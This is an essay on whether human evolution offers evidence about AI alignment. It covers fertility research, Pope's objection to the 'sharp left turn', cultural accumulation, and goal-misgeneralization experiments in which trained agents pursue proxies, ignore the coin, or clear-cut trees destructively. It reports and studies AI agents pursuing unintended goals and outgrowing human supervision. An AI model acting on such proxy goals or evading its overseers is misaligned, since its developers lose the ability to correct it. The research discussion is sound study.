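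The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes a description of organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers" and illustrates the difference with taste. If taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Instead, taste buds still respond to sugar and fat as they did when both were scarce.

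Tooby and Cosmides give the example of incest avoidance. People tend to lose sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in the first years of life. For most of our ancestors, those companions were siblings, so this tendency prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and the children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, even though they knew they were not related. The adaptation responded to shared childhood rather than kinship, so it ruled out partners who would have been suitable.

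One objection is that the distinction confuses how a system works with what it achieves. A chess computer only executes instructions, but it seeks good positions by executing them. The comparison fails when conditions change. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position still scores its possible moves by the same standard and picks the best. The kibbutz children had no mechanism that compared possible partners by expected descendants, so nothing corrected the mistake.

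### Whether small families pay off later

Low birth rates don't prove that people fail to maximize fitness, because having fewer children might produce more descendants in the long run. Suppose a couple with two children can give each a good start, and each child later has four children. A couple with six children can give each one less, and each later has only one child. The small family ends up with eight grandchildren and the large one with six. Some biologists have proposed that modern parents are making this trade, with wealth taking the place of food and protection.

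The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that people evolved to seek wealth and status, for themselves and their children, because these once predicted which children would survive and reproduce. In modern societies nearly all children survive and few adults are too poor to have a family, so seeking wealth and status can leave people with fewer descendants.

Kaplan and colleagues compared the two ideas in 1995 with data on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. As Kaplan and Jane Lancaster report in the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003), the men with the most children, more than twelve, also had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Children from large families earned less, but they did not have fewer children themselves. The researchers recruited only men, chose them opportunistically, and followed their descendants for just two generations.

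Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) ran a much stronger test in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They used national registers to trace the descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, following them to the end of 2009. Because the later generations were still having children, the researchers estimated each person's fitness by multiplying each living descendant's expected number of future children by the share of genes the descendant has in common with that person, then adding up the results. For example, a grandchild who can expect one more child adds 0.25 × 1, while a child past childbearing age adds nothing.

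Small families did bring social advantages. People who grew up with no more than one sibling had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more children. They were also more likely to attend university and had higher incomes. Some of this advantage reached their grandchildren, and it was greatest in families that were already well off.

None of it produced extra descendants. Estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children a person had, without levelling off even in the largest families, and the number of children alone accounted for 71 percent of the variation in estimated fitness. People in the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

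Health or temperament may partly explain why people with many children also had many later descendants, so the result doesn't prove that an extra child would have increased everyone's later descendants by as much. The result also comes from one country with a generous welfare state. But if small families were a successful long-term strategy, some sign of it should have appeared in three generations of descendants, and none did.

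### Family limitation before modern contraception

The history of birth rates fits only part of Yudkowsky's account, in which contraception arrived in a late burst of technology and separated human drives from reproduction.

According to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002), family sizes began to shrink in France at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and in most of Europe and North America between 1880 and 1920. The contraceptive pill did not go on sale until 1960. There are also hints that people limited their reproduction much earlier. Kaplan and Lancaster's chapter for the National Research Council describes herding societies in which men seem to marry fewer wives than they could afford, so that each child inherits more animals. Landowning families in Europe kept their estates whole by having some sons and daughters become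 celibate priests and nuns.

Some foragers limit their families by infanticide. Bugos and McCarthy, who did fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, recorded 54 cases in 141 births. Critics of the inner-goal argument infer that people never wanted as many children as possible, and that contraception gave them a new way to act on an old preference. Defenders answer that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because it comes after a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Both points hold. Women average about 6.1 children in populations that don't deliberately control births and only 2.6 in populations that do. But averages within the first group differ by as much as 6.5 children, so family size depended heavily on circumstances before modern contraceptives existed.

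Kaplan and colleagues offer an explanation of what changed. Among foragers, wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed mother conceived again sooner, so her body turned extra income into extra children. Women's bodies don't respond to money or land in a similar way. But people also evolved a willingness to invest in their own and their children's skills, and an economy that rewards education strongly encourages this investment. They study for longer, spend more on each child and start families later. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had an average of 2.77 children, compared with 1.43 for those with graduate degrees.

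Fertility declines with age, so starting late can also leave people with fewer children than they wanted. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this happens to many educated people. To that extent, a low birth rate is poor evidence about goals. If a woman wanted three children and had one, the size of her family is no evidence that she wanted the wrong thing.

### How fast selection could respond

If some people have inherited a stronger desire for children, natural selection should now be making that desire more common. Defenders of the inner-goal argument accept this, and expect that after enough millennia men would be born with an urge to donate to sperm banks. Their argument depends on selection acting slowly compared with changes in how people live.

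The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how fast selection could raise fertility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that families average two children with a variance of 2, and that family size has a heritability of 0.1. Large families supply more of the next generation, so the average member of that generation comes from a family of three. The selection differential is then 1, and the response is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 children per generation. At that rate, selection would take 35 generations, or about 900 years, to reverse a fall from 6.1 children to 2.6. Fertility fell markedly across much of Asia and Latin America in the twenty years after 1965.

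A heritability of 0.1 may even be too high for the Swedish cohort. People from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison adjusts for social class and several other factors, and more of the children in large families died young. Still, it suggests that family size passed only weakly from parents to children, through either genes or upbringing.

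Selection continues in modern populations. Goodman and colleagues report that studies consistently find that it favours people who have their first child earlier, and that one study of American women found that it also favours lower cholesterol and blood pressure. These studies use number of children as a measure of fitness, and the Swedish results support that choice. However, Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they could not tell whether differences in fertility were changing the frequency of any gene.

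### Three readings of the same record

On the most pessimistic reading, humans are about as badly misaligned with fitness as they could be. A man can father hundreds of children through sperm banks with very little effort, but almost no men try, even among biologists who understand exactly what they are giving up. A common reply is that sperm banks did not exist in our ancestors' time, so selection could not have produced a drive to use them. This explains the misalignment but does not refute it, because a person who wanted genetic descendants above all could plan to use a sperm bank without having a specific drive to do so.

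Other writers say that humans still want what selection favoured. Our ancestors needed more than a desire for sex, since a baby nobody wanted to care for would die. Selection therefore produced separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, along with desires for status, company and much else. These desires persist, and in one 2022 poll only 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any. On this view, modern life has changed how much weight people give each desire, as the move from foraging to farming did, but it has not replaced the desires.

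This reading may be unfalsifiable. If the target is whatever traits selection produced, people will always have them, just as they have two eyes. The claim is informative only if it is about persistence. The desires could have faded or changed beyond recognition in cities and offices, but they did not, which is mild evidence that inner goals can be stable in new surroundings. Whether those goals matched the selection criterion in the first place is a separate question that depends on whether natural selection has an objective at all.

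A third reading, which one critic defended in 2026, is that humans are partly aligned. Most people want there to be a future with people like themselves in it, and there are now billions of people. A stronger urge to reproduce might even have led to fewer people by leaving less time for the inventions that allowed the population to grow, but nobody can test this. Population size is also the wrong measure, because fitness is relative. The wish for children is better evidence of partial alignment, though wanting two children is very different from wanting as many descendants as possible.

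These readings disagree less about the facts than about the comparison to make.

| Comparison | Result for people in rich countries |
|---|---|
| Children people have, against the most they could have | Very far apart |
| Children people have, against the number that leaves the most descendants | Far apart |
| Children people have or want, against having none | Most people have or want some |
| Present desires, against those of ancestors | Largely the same |
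| What people aim at, against fitness itself | Almost nobody aims at fitness |

Biology doesn't settle which comparison is right. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that fitness describes how well a heritable design tends to do, not how many children an individual happens to have. Tooby and Cosmides add that genes in the same body can benefit from different outcomes. The genes in mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy, normally pass only from mothers to children, so a son doesn't normally pass them on, though he can pass on most of the other genes he inherits from his mother. A precise measure of a person's alignment with fitness would first have to specify which genes count.

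### Pope's objection about separate training runs

All three readings compare modern people with their ancestors, and the inner-goal argument treats this as a comparison between training and use. Pope disputes this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Brains learn throughout life from rewards and prediction errors, so Pope argues that a person born today is the product of a new training run on different data, not an ancient human in a modern environment. If engineers used the same code to train one network on French text and another on Japanese text, nobody would say that the French network had generalized badly to Japanese.

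How well this objection works depends on how much of the behaviour is inborn. Babies like sweetness without learning to. Selection did most of the shaping of such a drive, and the same inherited mechanism now operates where there are supermarkets. Tooby and Cosmides's description of an organism as inheriting programs that take their inputs from present conditions fits such cases well. The shift from nourishing fruit to sugary snacks then does resemble moving a trained system to a new environment.

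Family size is different because the number of children people want depends on schooling, wages and what their neighbours do, all of which they learn about as they grow up. Someone raised in a farming village in 1800 and someone raised in Stockholm in 1980 have had very different training, so Pope's description is more accurate here. The kibbutz children also partly fit it, because a different childhood produced different adult preferences, but they inherited the rule that turned shared childhood into aversion.

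Adults who meet a new option partway through life provide another test. A woman born in 1930 was already an adult when the pill appeared, and many women of that generation chose to use it. Their brains had done most of their learning in a world without it, so their situation is closer to deploying a trained system than Pope's description allows. But their choice wasn't much of a failure, because their brains had never rewarded them for genetic fitness. They used the pill to get things they already valued, such as sex, a career or enough time for the children they had. Someone who knew them could have predicted how their values would generalize to the new option.

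Pope's objection therefore weakens one part of the inner-goal argument, the claim that new conditions turned a small mismatch into a large one. The fall in family size is the most dramatic evidence for that claim, but it is also the case where learning matters most. The mismatch itself remains, because ancestors with eight children were not aiming at fitness either, and changed conditions only made this visible. Pope agrees that the gap between fitness and human values is "near-total", but explains it by saying that selection could only shape a learner and could not write goals into the finished brain.

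An AI company that runs its training code again on new data gets a new model, which may have different goals from the last one, but the company can test it before release. An AI that keeps learning during use doesn't pause for testing before each change, and in that respect it would be more like a person.

### What the human record supports

The record firmly supports the weak form of the inner-goal argument. Selection acted on reproductive success throughout our species' history, yet it produced people who understand reproductive success, could achieve much more of it, and mostly choose other things. The Swedish results rule out the most plausible defense of the idea that people are secretly maximizing it.

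The strong form has much less support, partly because humans are the only species that has become able to understand fitness and decide whether to pursue it. Nobody knows whether they are typical. The people judging the evidence are also human, so they find human desires reasonable and can recognize them in ancient stories, which makes it easy to see continuity with their ancestors. An observer who cared only about gene frequencies might find the same desires bizarre. Neither point of view provides an estimate of how likely an AI's goals are to differ from its developers' aims, or how harmful the difference would be.

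Both sides can use the fact that departures from fitness follow a pattern. Kaplan and colleagues predicted that education would lead people to start families later and have fewer children, and survey data matched the prediction. If inner goals depart from a criterion in regular ways, developers may be able to learn the patterns and plan for them, as the optimists hope. But researchers worked out this explanation long after birth rates had begun to fall, and Kaplan and colleagues did some of the analyses before they had formed the hypotheses. Foreseeing the change by watching foragers would have been far harder, because their striving for skill and status still tended to bring them more surviving children.

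## Human culture as evidence about sudden capability gains

The capability-jump argument relies on a different part of human history. People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours and made stone tools, and their descendants make nuclear weapons. Soares expects AI abilities to spread to new domains in a similar way, and alignment to fail when this happens. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope agrees that humans made such a jump, but he attributes it to culture and argues that AI development has no equivalent.

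### Learning that died with the learner

Pope argues that when most animals die, nearly everything they learned during their lives disappears, and their offspring start again with genes that selection has barely changed. Human parents and teachers, however, pass on part of what they know, so each generation has better material to learn from than the last. Pope compares this to distillation in machine learning, in which a new model trains on the output of an older one.

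Pope estimates how much faster culture could be than selection. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, then

2 × 31.6 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

Natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates the equivalent of 126,000 updates in that time, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

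The arithmetic is correct, but it counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Counting bits gives a much smaller advantage. At the earlier estimate of one useful bit per waking minute, a child learns about 7 million bits in 20 years. One person's contribution to culture, at one ten-thousandth of that, would be 700 bits. This is only 14 times the roughly 50 bits that selection could add per generation in the idealized population described earlier. A group can pool the discoveries of many people, which raises the figure again. Culture is faster by either measure, but the factor of 100,000 is very uncertain.

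In the Price equation, culture belongs to the transmission term, E(wΔz). Let z be the knowledge and skill a person has before discovering anything on their own. The selection term is positive if people who start with more of it leave more descendants. Δz is how much more a child starts with than its parent did. If parents pass on nothing they have learned, Δz is close to zero apart from mutation. If they teach what they have learned, Δz can be large for nearly everyone, and average knowledge rises even when every family has the same number of children.

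Frank calls learning heritable if an individual passes on what it has learned and non-heritable if it passes on only what it started with. Non-heritable learning can still speed up evolution. In a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, which Frank simplifies, each individual inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings brings success. All the others are equally bad, so selection can't favor strings that are closer to the right one. Individuals can change their digits at random during life, but they pass on only the string they were born with.

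Suppose each individual makes 100 attempts, always starting from its inherited string and flipping each digit with probability 0.1. An individual born with one wrong digit has a 74 percent chance of finding the right string. The chance is 14 percent with two wrong digits and 1.7 percent with three, so selection can favour strings that are closer to the target. Learning therefore affects which genes survive, and what an animal learns is not entirely lost at death. But a whole lifetime of learning affects selection only through a single score, so Pope is right that most of the detail disappears.

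### Whether culture was new

Jan Kulveit's reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), objects that animals had ways to pass on information outside the genome long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. If passing on more information this way was so valuable, it is odd that no earlier species took full advantage of it. Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in some regions of the monkey brain, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for imitation. But monkeys that have these neurons rarely copy new techniques from one another, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

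Kulveit thinks the decisive event may have been the start of a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain. An idea spreads when each person who has it passes it to more than one other person on average. Once this began, cultural evolution could produce the use of fire, symbolic language and trade much faster than genetic evolution could. Humans might then have evolved a greater capacity for teaching because they finally had something worth teaching. The capacity would be a result of the jump in human capabilities rather than its cause, just as the docility of chihuahuas is a result of domestication.

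In a toy example, anyone who recites one particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Our ancestors could easily have memorized 128 bits (16 bytes), so they had the capacity long before they had the string. If one person in 10,000 then discovered it and only that person's descendants learned it, the share who knew it would pass one half in about 23 generations, or less than 600 years, without any change in the brain. Kulveit claims only that we know too little to rule out something similar.

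### Brains, tools and animal traditions

The fossil record contains no sudden change in brain size that could explain the jump. Our ancestors 3 million years ago had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 today. This tripling averages less than 0.001 percent per generation over 120,000 generations, although the pace varied. Some human brains had reached modern size by 300,000 years ago, and Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours.

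Neuron counts also suggest a change of degree. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's. An elephant has about three times as many as a human, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. This evidence doesn't rule out a small change in wiring that made language possible, because skulls preserve the size and rough shape of a brain but not its connections.

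Stone tools are older than our species. The oldest known examples are about 3.3 million years old, and toolmakers used short sequences of steps for most of the next 2 million years. Much longer sequences appear from about 600,000 years ago. Archaeologists interpret these as evidence of cumulative culture, in which people build on techniques they could not have invented alone. If that is right, cumulative culture began before *Homo sapiens* and took hundreds of thousands of years to produce farming.

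Neanderthal technology changed far more slowly than ours has in the past 12,000 years, but it did improve. Neanderthals learned to shape a stone in advance so that it would yield a flake of the right form, and they made glue from birch bark. A commenter on Kulveit's post overstates the contrast with our species' accelerating progress by claiming that Neanderthal tools did not improve in 500,000 years.

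Other animals also have traditions. Young chimpanzees in some West African forests spend years learning to crack nuts with stones, and archaeologists have found stones that chimpanzees used this way about 4,300 years ago. The method seems to have changed little since then. Homing pigeons can improve on what they learn. When researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced member of a pair with a novice, the pairs gradually developed more direct routes home. Kulveit is right that cultural transmission is older than humans, but no other species has accumulated anything close to human technology.

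### How a small improvement can have a large effect

Another commenter below Kulveit's post offers a way to reconcile old traditions with a recent jump. Knowledge accumulates only if a generation gains more than it loses through death and poor teaching. In a simple version of this idea, a generation receives K units of knowledge and discovers d more. The next generation learns a share f of the total:

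next K = f × (K + d)

Knowledge stops growing when losses equal discoveries, at K = fd/(1 − f).

| Share passed on | Level at which knowledge stops growing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 generation's discoveries |
| 90% | 9 generations' discoveries |
| 99% | 99 generations' discoveries |
| 100% | No limit |

If each generation of a species passes on half of its knowledge, the species' culture soon stops growing. At that point the transmission term of the Price equation is zero, even though parents still teach their young. Raising the share from 90 to 99 percent makes the final level of knowledge 11 times as high. A modest improvement in memory, language or patience with children could therefore have greatly increased how much knowledge accumulated, without a comparably large change in the brain.

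The model supports Pope's view that brains could improve smoothly while human abilities jumped. It also implies that the jump is less specific to evolution than Pope suggests, since any system that builds on its own results could cross a similar threshold. But at 99 percent, knowledge starting from zero takes 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, to get halfway to the new ceiling.

### The clock on which the jump was sudden

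| Development | Years ago | Generations ago, at 25 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million | 132,000 |
| Much longer toolmaking sequences | 600,000 | 24,000 |
| Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 12,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 | 480 |
| Writing | 5,000 | 200 |
| Industrial revolution | 250 | 10 |

Human progress since the start of farming has been far faster than natural selection, which at 50 bits per generation could have added only 24,000 bits (3 kilobytes) to the genome in that time. But most of that progress was slow relative to a human life. A farmer 8,000 years ago probably used much the same tools as their grandparents.

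One of Kulveit's commenters argues that farming is a better candidate for the sharp turn than the origin of our species, which at first brought only a moderate advantage over other hominids. Farming also began independently in about six places, which would be a strange coincidence if it had depended on a single lucky discovery, as in the example of the spell. A milder climate or a slow build-up of knowledge about plants could more easily explain the repeated starts.

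AI developers need to know whether a sudden capability gain would leave them enough time to notice a problem and respond. Human history cannot settle this, because it shows only that cultural learning was much faster than natural selection, which needed many generations to respond. Developers can respond within days, but AI systems can also learn that quickly.

### Whether a known cause removes the evidence

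In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argues that Pope goes much too far in giving human evolution no weight in forecasts about AI. If civilization had instead taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains in ability and people who consciously pursued genetic fitness, observers would surely worry less about AI. The fast progress we actually see should therefore be at least slightly worrying.

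Pope answers in the comments on that post that the human jump would have been almost certain even if optimization had no general tendency to produce jumps. Since we would expect to see the jump either way, it is not evidence that the tendency exists.

The size of the disagreement depends on how likely the human jump would have been without such a general tendency. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that the tendency exists, and that the jump was certain if it does. If the jump would have had only a 5 percent chance without the tendency, observing the jump raises our estimate from 20 to 83 percent. If it would have had a 50 percent chance, the estimate rises to 33 percent. If it would have happened anyway, as Pope believes, the estimate stays at 20 percent.

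Kulveit's objection matters because Pope can assign a probability close to 1 only if the explanation from culture is close to complete, and the archaeological record has too many gaps to show that it is. The human case is therefore still evidence for a general tendency, but it is weak because culture explains much of the jump and the jump happened only once.

### What AI development keeps and discards

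Pope's claim about AI is easier to check. On this account, the human jump was so large because each brain had gone through billions of learning steps for every step of selection, and almost none of what it learned had reached the next generation. An AI developer who wanted to recreate this would have to train a huge number of small models, delete each one, and use only their final scores to adjust the design of the next batch. Developers instead put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the weights.

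Researchers have tried training processes with two levels, but the difference in computation between the levels was far smaller than in human evolution. According to Pope, one such method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner level as in the outer one. Researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level.

Companies usually train each major model from scratch, which seems to waste the computation used to train earlier ones. Pope replies that each new model uses so much more computation that reusing the earlier computation would add little. If every model uses four times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Reusing all of it would help, but by far less than a factor of 100,000. New models also train on text that older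 models wrote or selected, so some of the earlier learning already carries over.

What a model learns during use is a better match for the knowledge that died with our ancestors. In Kulveit's example, a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new conversation, where the model no longer has that information. In 2026, engineers still collect the data and design the training signals for each stage of a model's development. A released model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. In Frank's terms, learning within a session is non-heritable unless someone saves it in notes or trains a model on it.

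Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this reserve. Suppose people hold a billion sessions a day with a model, and one in a thousand produces 1,000 bits of correct, useful, new knowledge. That is a billion bits a day, or about 46 gigabytes a year. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, takes up 40 terabytes, nearly 900 times as much. The discarded knowledge could still be more valuable per byte, because it would include lessons from real work that nobody has written down.

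A company can store these sessions and train on them later, within the limits of its agreements with users, whereas an animal's memories are lost when it dies. The main obstacle is finding the few lessons worth keeping and adding them to the weights without damaging the model's existing knowledge. A better method could let a model learn from several years of stored sessions at once, which would be a smaller version of Pope's mechanism.

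### Autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes expects a jump that needs no such reserve. In a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. The program AlphaZero also learned without human examples. It played chess and Go against itself and went from random play to superhuman strength within days. Byrnes argues that an AI able to learn this way in every field could improve just as abruptly.

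In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that this kind of progress requires a learner to generate new ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them so that later ideas can build on them. Byrnes thinks that Pope's account of culture covers only the first of these, the generation and transmission of ideas. In early 2025, Byrnes judged that public AI models did not combine all three, because what they worked out in one session did not permanently correct what they knew.

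Pope replied that autonomous learning works only where a system can recognize good answers better than it can produce them. Suppose a model proves a certain kind of theorem once in 100 attempts on average. In 100 attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A proof checker such as Lean can identify the correct proof with certainty, and training the model on that proof makes the next success more likely.

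An unreliable judge makes this much harder. If 1 percent of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, only 2.6 percent of the answers it accepts will be correct. Repeated rounds would still help if the judge's mistakes were random, but they rarely are, and training would also reinforce whatever kinds of wrong answer the judge tends to accept.

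AI systems have now proved long-standing conjectures with proofs verified by Lean, which confirms Byrnes's expectation that AI could go far beyond existing knowledge where such a checker exists. But Byrnes points out that human mathematicians built their whole subject without proof checkers, by developing a sense of which ideas are coherent. People use the same sense in business, law and military strategy, where no program can certify an answer. If AI systems acquired judgment that improved with practice in every field, the limit Pope describes would keep rising.

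A commenter replying to Byrnes questions whether this would happen suddenly. A jump would require one large improvement in algorithms, and the commenter sees no particular reason to expect autonomous learning to arrive in a single step when other techniques have improved gradually. Byrnes partly agrees, and expects the transition to take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years. Although slower than AlphaZero, that would still be less time than most governments need to pass and enforce a law.

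### Measured trends and AI research

The performance of AI models has so far risen steeply but fairly regularly. Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI describes predicting some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. In early 2025 this was about an hour for the best models, and METR found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

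At that rate, models would have reached eight-hour tasks in late 2026. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has matched or exceeded the trend. Even so, a 100,000-fold increase at the same rate would take almost ten years.

Smooth progress in AI so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later. In the comments on Byrnes's review, one reader expects gradual progress because more computation brings diminishing returns. The reader cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computation needed for pretraining grows with the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much. Byrnes replies that humans progressed from stone tools to nuclear weapons without any increase in their brains' computing power. AI models have improved because people keep supplying them with more computation, better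 data and new training methods, so the trend may be a poor guide to a system that improves without this help.

AI systems have also begun to supply some of that help, writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the research. Pope listed two ways progress could become very fast: AI systems could do AI research, or they could seek out new training data. Mowshowitz considers both closely analogous to culture, since humans also worked out how to teach one another and produced material to teach from. Pope sees only a loose resemblance and expects a smaller jump, because neither would suddenly introduce an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

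Gradual automation can still cause a sudden acceleration near the end, because automating the last few tasks that require people speeds up research more than automating all the earlier ones. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The project then takes 10 days, a tenfold speedup. If AI does 99 days' worth, the project takes one day, a hundredfold speedup.

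Experiments may be among those last tasks. In an example from the comments on Pope's post, a human researcher spends a week designing a training run that takes three weeks and succeeds half the time. An AI designs a better one in an hour, with a 75 percent chance of success, but the run still takes three weeks. The AI gets only about twice as many successes per day, although it thinks far faster than the human. How sharply progress accelerates depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for results, and human prehistory is not evidence about that.

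### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Soares expects alignment to fail as an AI's abilities generalize, because feedback from the world corrects false beliefs and failed plans but not goals. Byrnes's review describes an opposing argument, which it attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to create a deadly virus can still firmly oppose creating one. An AI could likewise learn human preferences about actions that neither it nor anyone else can yet carry out, and in that sense its alignment would generalize further than its abilities.

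Byrnes accepts this for an AI that is robustly motivated to respect those preferences, but doubts that the motivation would survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world. He imagines Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness. Ev gave them a taste for sweet food and a liking for new places, checked that they behaved well in Africa, and left. Ev returns today to find people who drink cola, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and take drugs to suppress their hunger or fertility. They still have the drives Ev gave them, but they satisfy or alter those drives in ways Ev did not foresee.

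In the story, a surprising outcome isn't necessarily a failure. Nobody can say whether Ev should be disappointed, because many different aims could have led to the same design. One of Byrnes's commenters also notes that some behavior has stayed the same; for example, people still avoid injury, even though they now have to watch for cars instead of lions. The commenter expects that a rule such as not killing people, which training would reinforce very strongly, would persist in the same way.

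Evolution supports only part of Soares's argument. It shows that a learner with crude inborn rewards will find unexpected ways to satisfy them once it has more power over its surroundings. But our ancestors never aimed at fitness, so evolution gives no example of a learner that had the goal its designer intended and then lost it when its abilities suddenly grew.

Evidence from AI engineering is more direct. Pope compared eight alignment techniques with eleven advances in capability and did not expect any of the advances to make any of the techniques useless. For example, training on human feedback should still work after developers find a better balance between model size and data. Pope made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, because a new architecture could disrupt them. Pope also proposed testing this by picking one technique and one advance at random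 and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

Mowshowitz replies that all of these advances left AI below the level at which Soares expects alignment to fail. The comparison is good evidence about the next ordinary improvement, but much weaker evidence about a system that can outthink its overseers. Unlike Ev, who was absent for 100,000 years, developers can watch an AI while it learns and intervene. Byrnes considers this difference important, but expects people to have trouble supervising an AI once it develops ideas they cannot follow.

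## Goals observed in AI systems trained by gradient descent

Humans evolved only once, but researchers can train many AI systems and observe what each one pursues. Someone who reasons from evolution should expect that these systems will learn proxies for the intended goal, that the difference between the proxies and the goal will show when conditions change, and that training for good conduct will improve behaviour mainly in situations like those in training. A result supports this reasoning only if the reasoning made it more likely than the opposite result. Many findings about AI are merely compatible with the reasoning, which is much weaker support.

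### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what earned the reward.

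An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so success rates can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may have come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out what their agent was heading for. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times that it got there. They had trained it with PPO, which trains a critic to estimate how much reward is still to come and an actor that chooses moves and learns from those estimates. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go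 right. The mismatch between the reward and the critic loosely resembles the gap between fitness and the brain's rewards, and the mismatch between the critic and the actor loosely resembles the gap between those rewards and adult values.

The first three examples in this table come from Langosco and colleagues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added more, including the last two.

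| Setting | What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the yellow gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which were twice as common as keys | Keys were twice as common as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
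| Coloured spheres | Visiting spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that did so | The bot used a wrong order | Followed the bot and kept losing reward |
| Apples and monsters | Collecting apples and avoiding monsters for 25 steps | Episodes lasted 200 steps, and most monsters were soon gone | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |

Training cannot separate two goals that lead to identical behaviour. But in some of these settings the reward did distinguish between the goals, and the agent still pursued the proxy. The agent among the monsters sometimes earned reward for apples but never for a shield. In the cheese maze, the researchers also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

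In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, the agent itself changed the conditions. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping more always increased its reward. Once skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back. The agent was learning throughout, so continued training doesn't guarantee that harmful behavior will be corrected before it does damage. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the capability-jump argument, because greater skill alone made a useful habit destructive.

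Reasoning from evolution did predict these results. Hubinger had suggested a version of the cheese maze before anyone ran it, and Langosco and colleagues compare their agents' proxies to the human desire for food and love. But Shah and colleagues explain that the results also follow from ordinary statistics, because more than one solution fits the training data. The analogy with evolution doesn't explain why the maze agent preferred colour to shape.

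Natural selection also has no developer who can change the training environment to correct a learned goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably. A developer who suspects a particular proxy can often break its link with the reward with little effort, but it is difficult to identify the right proxy.

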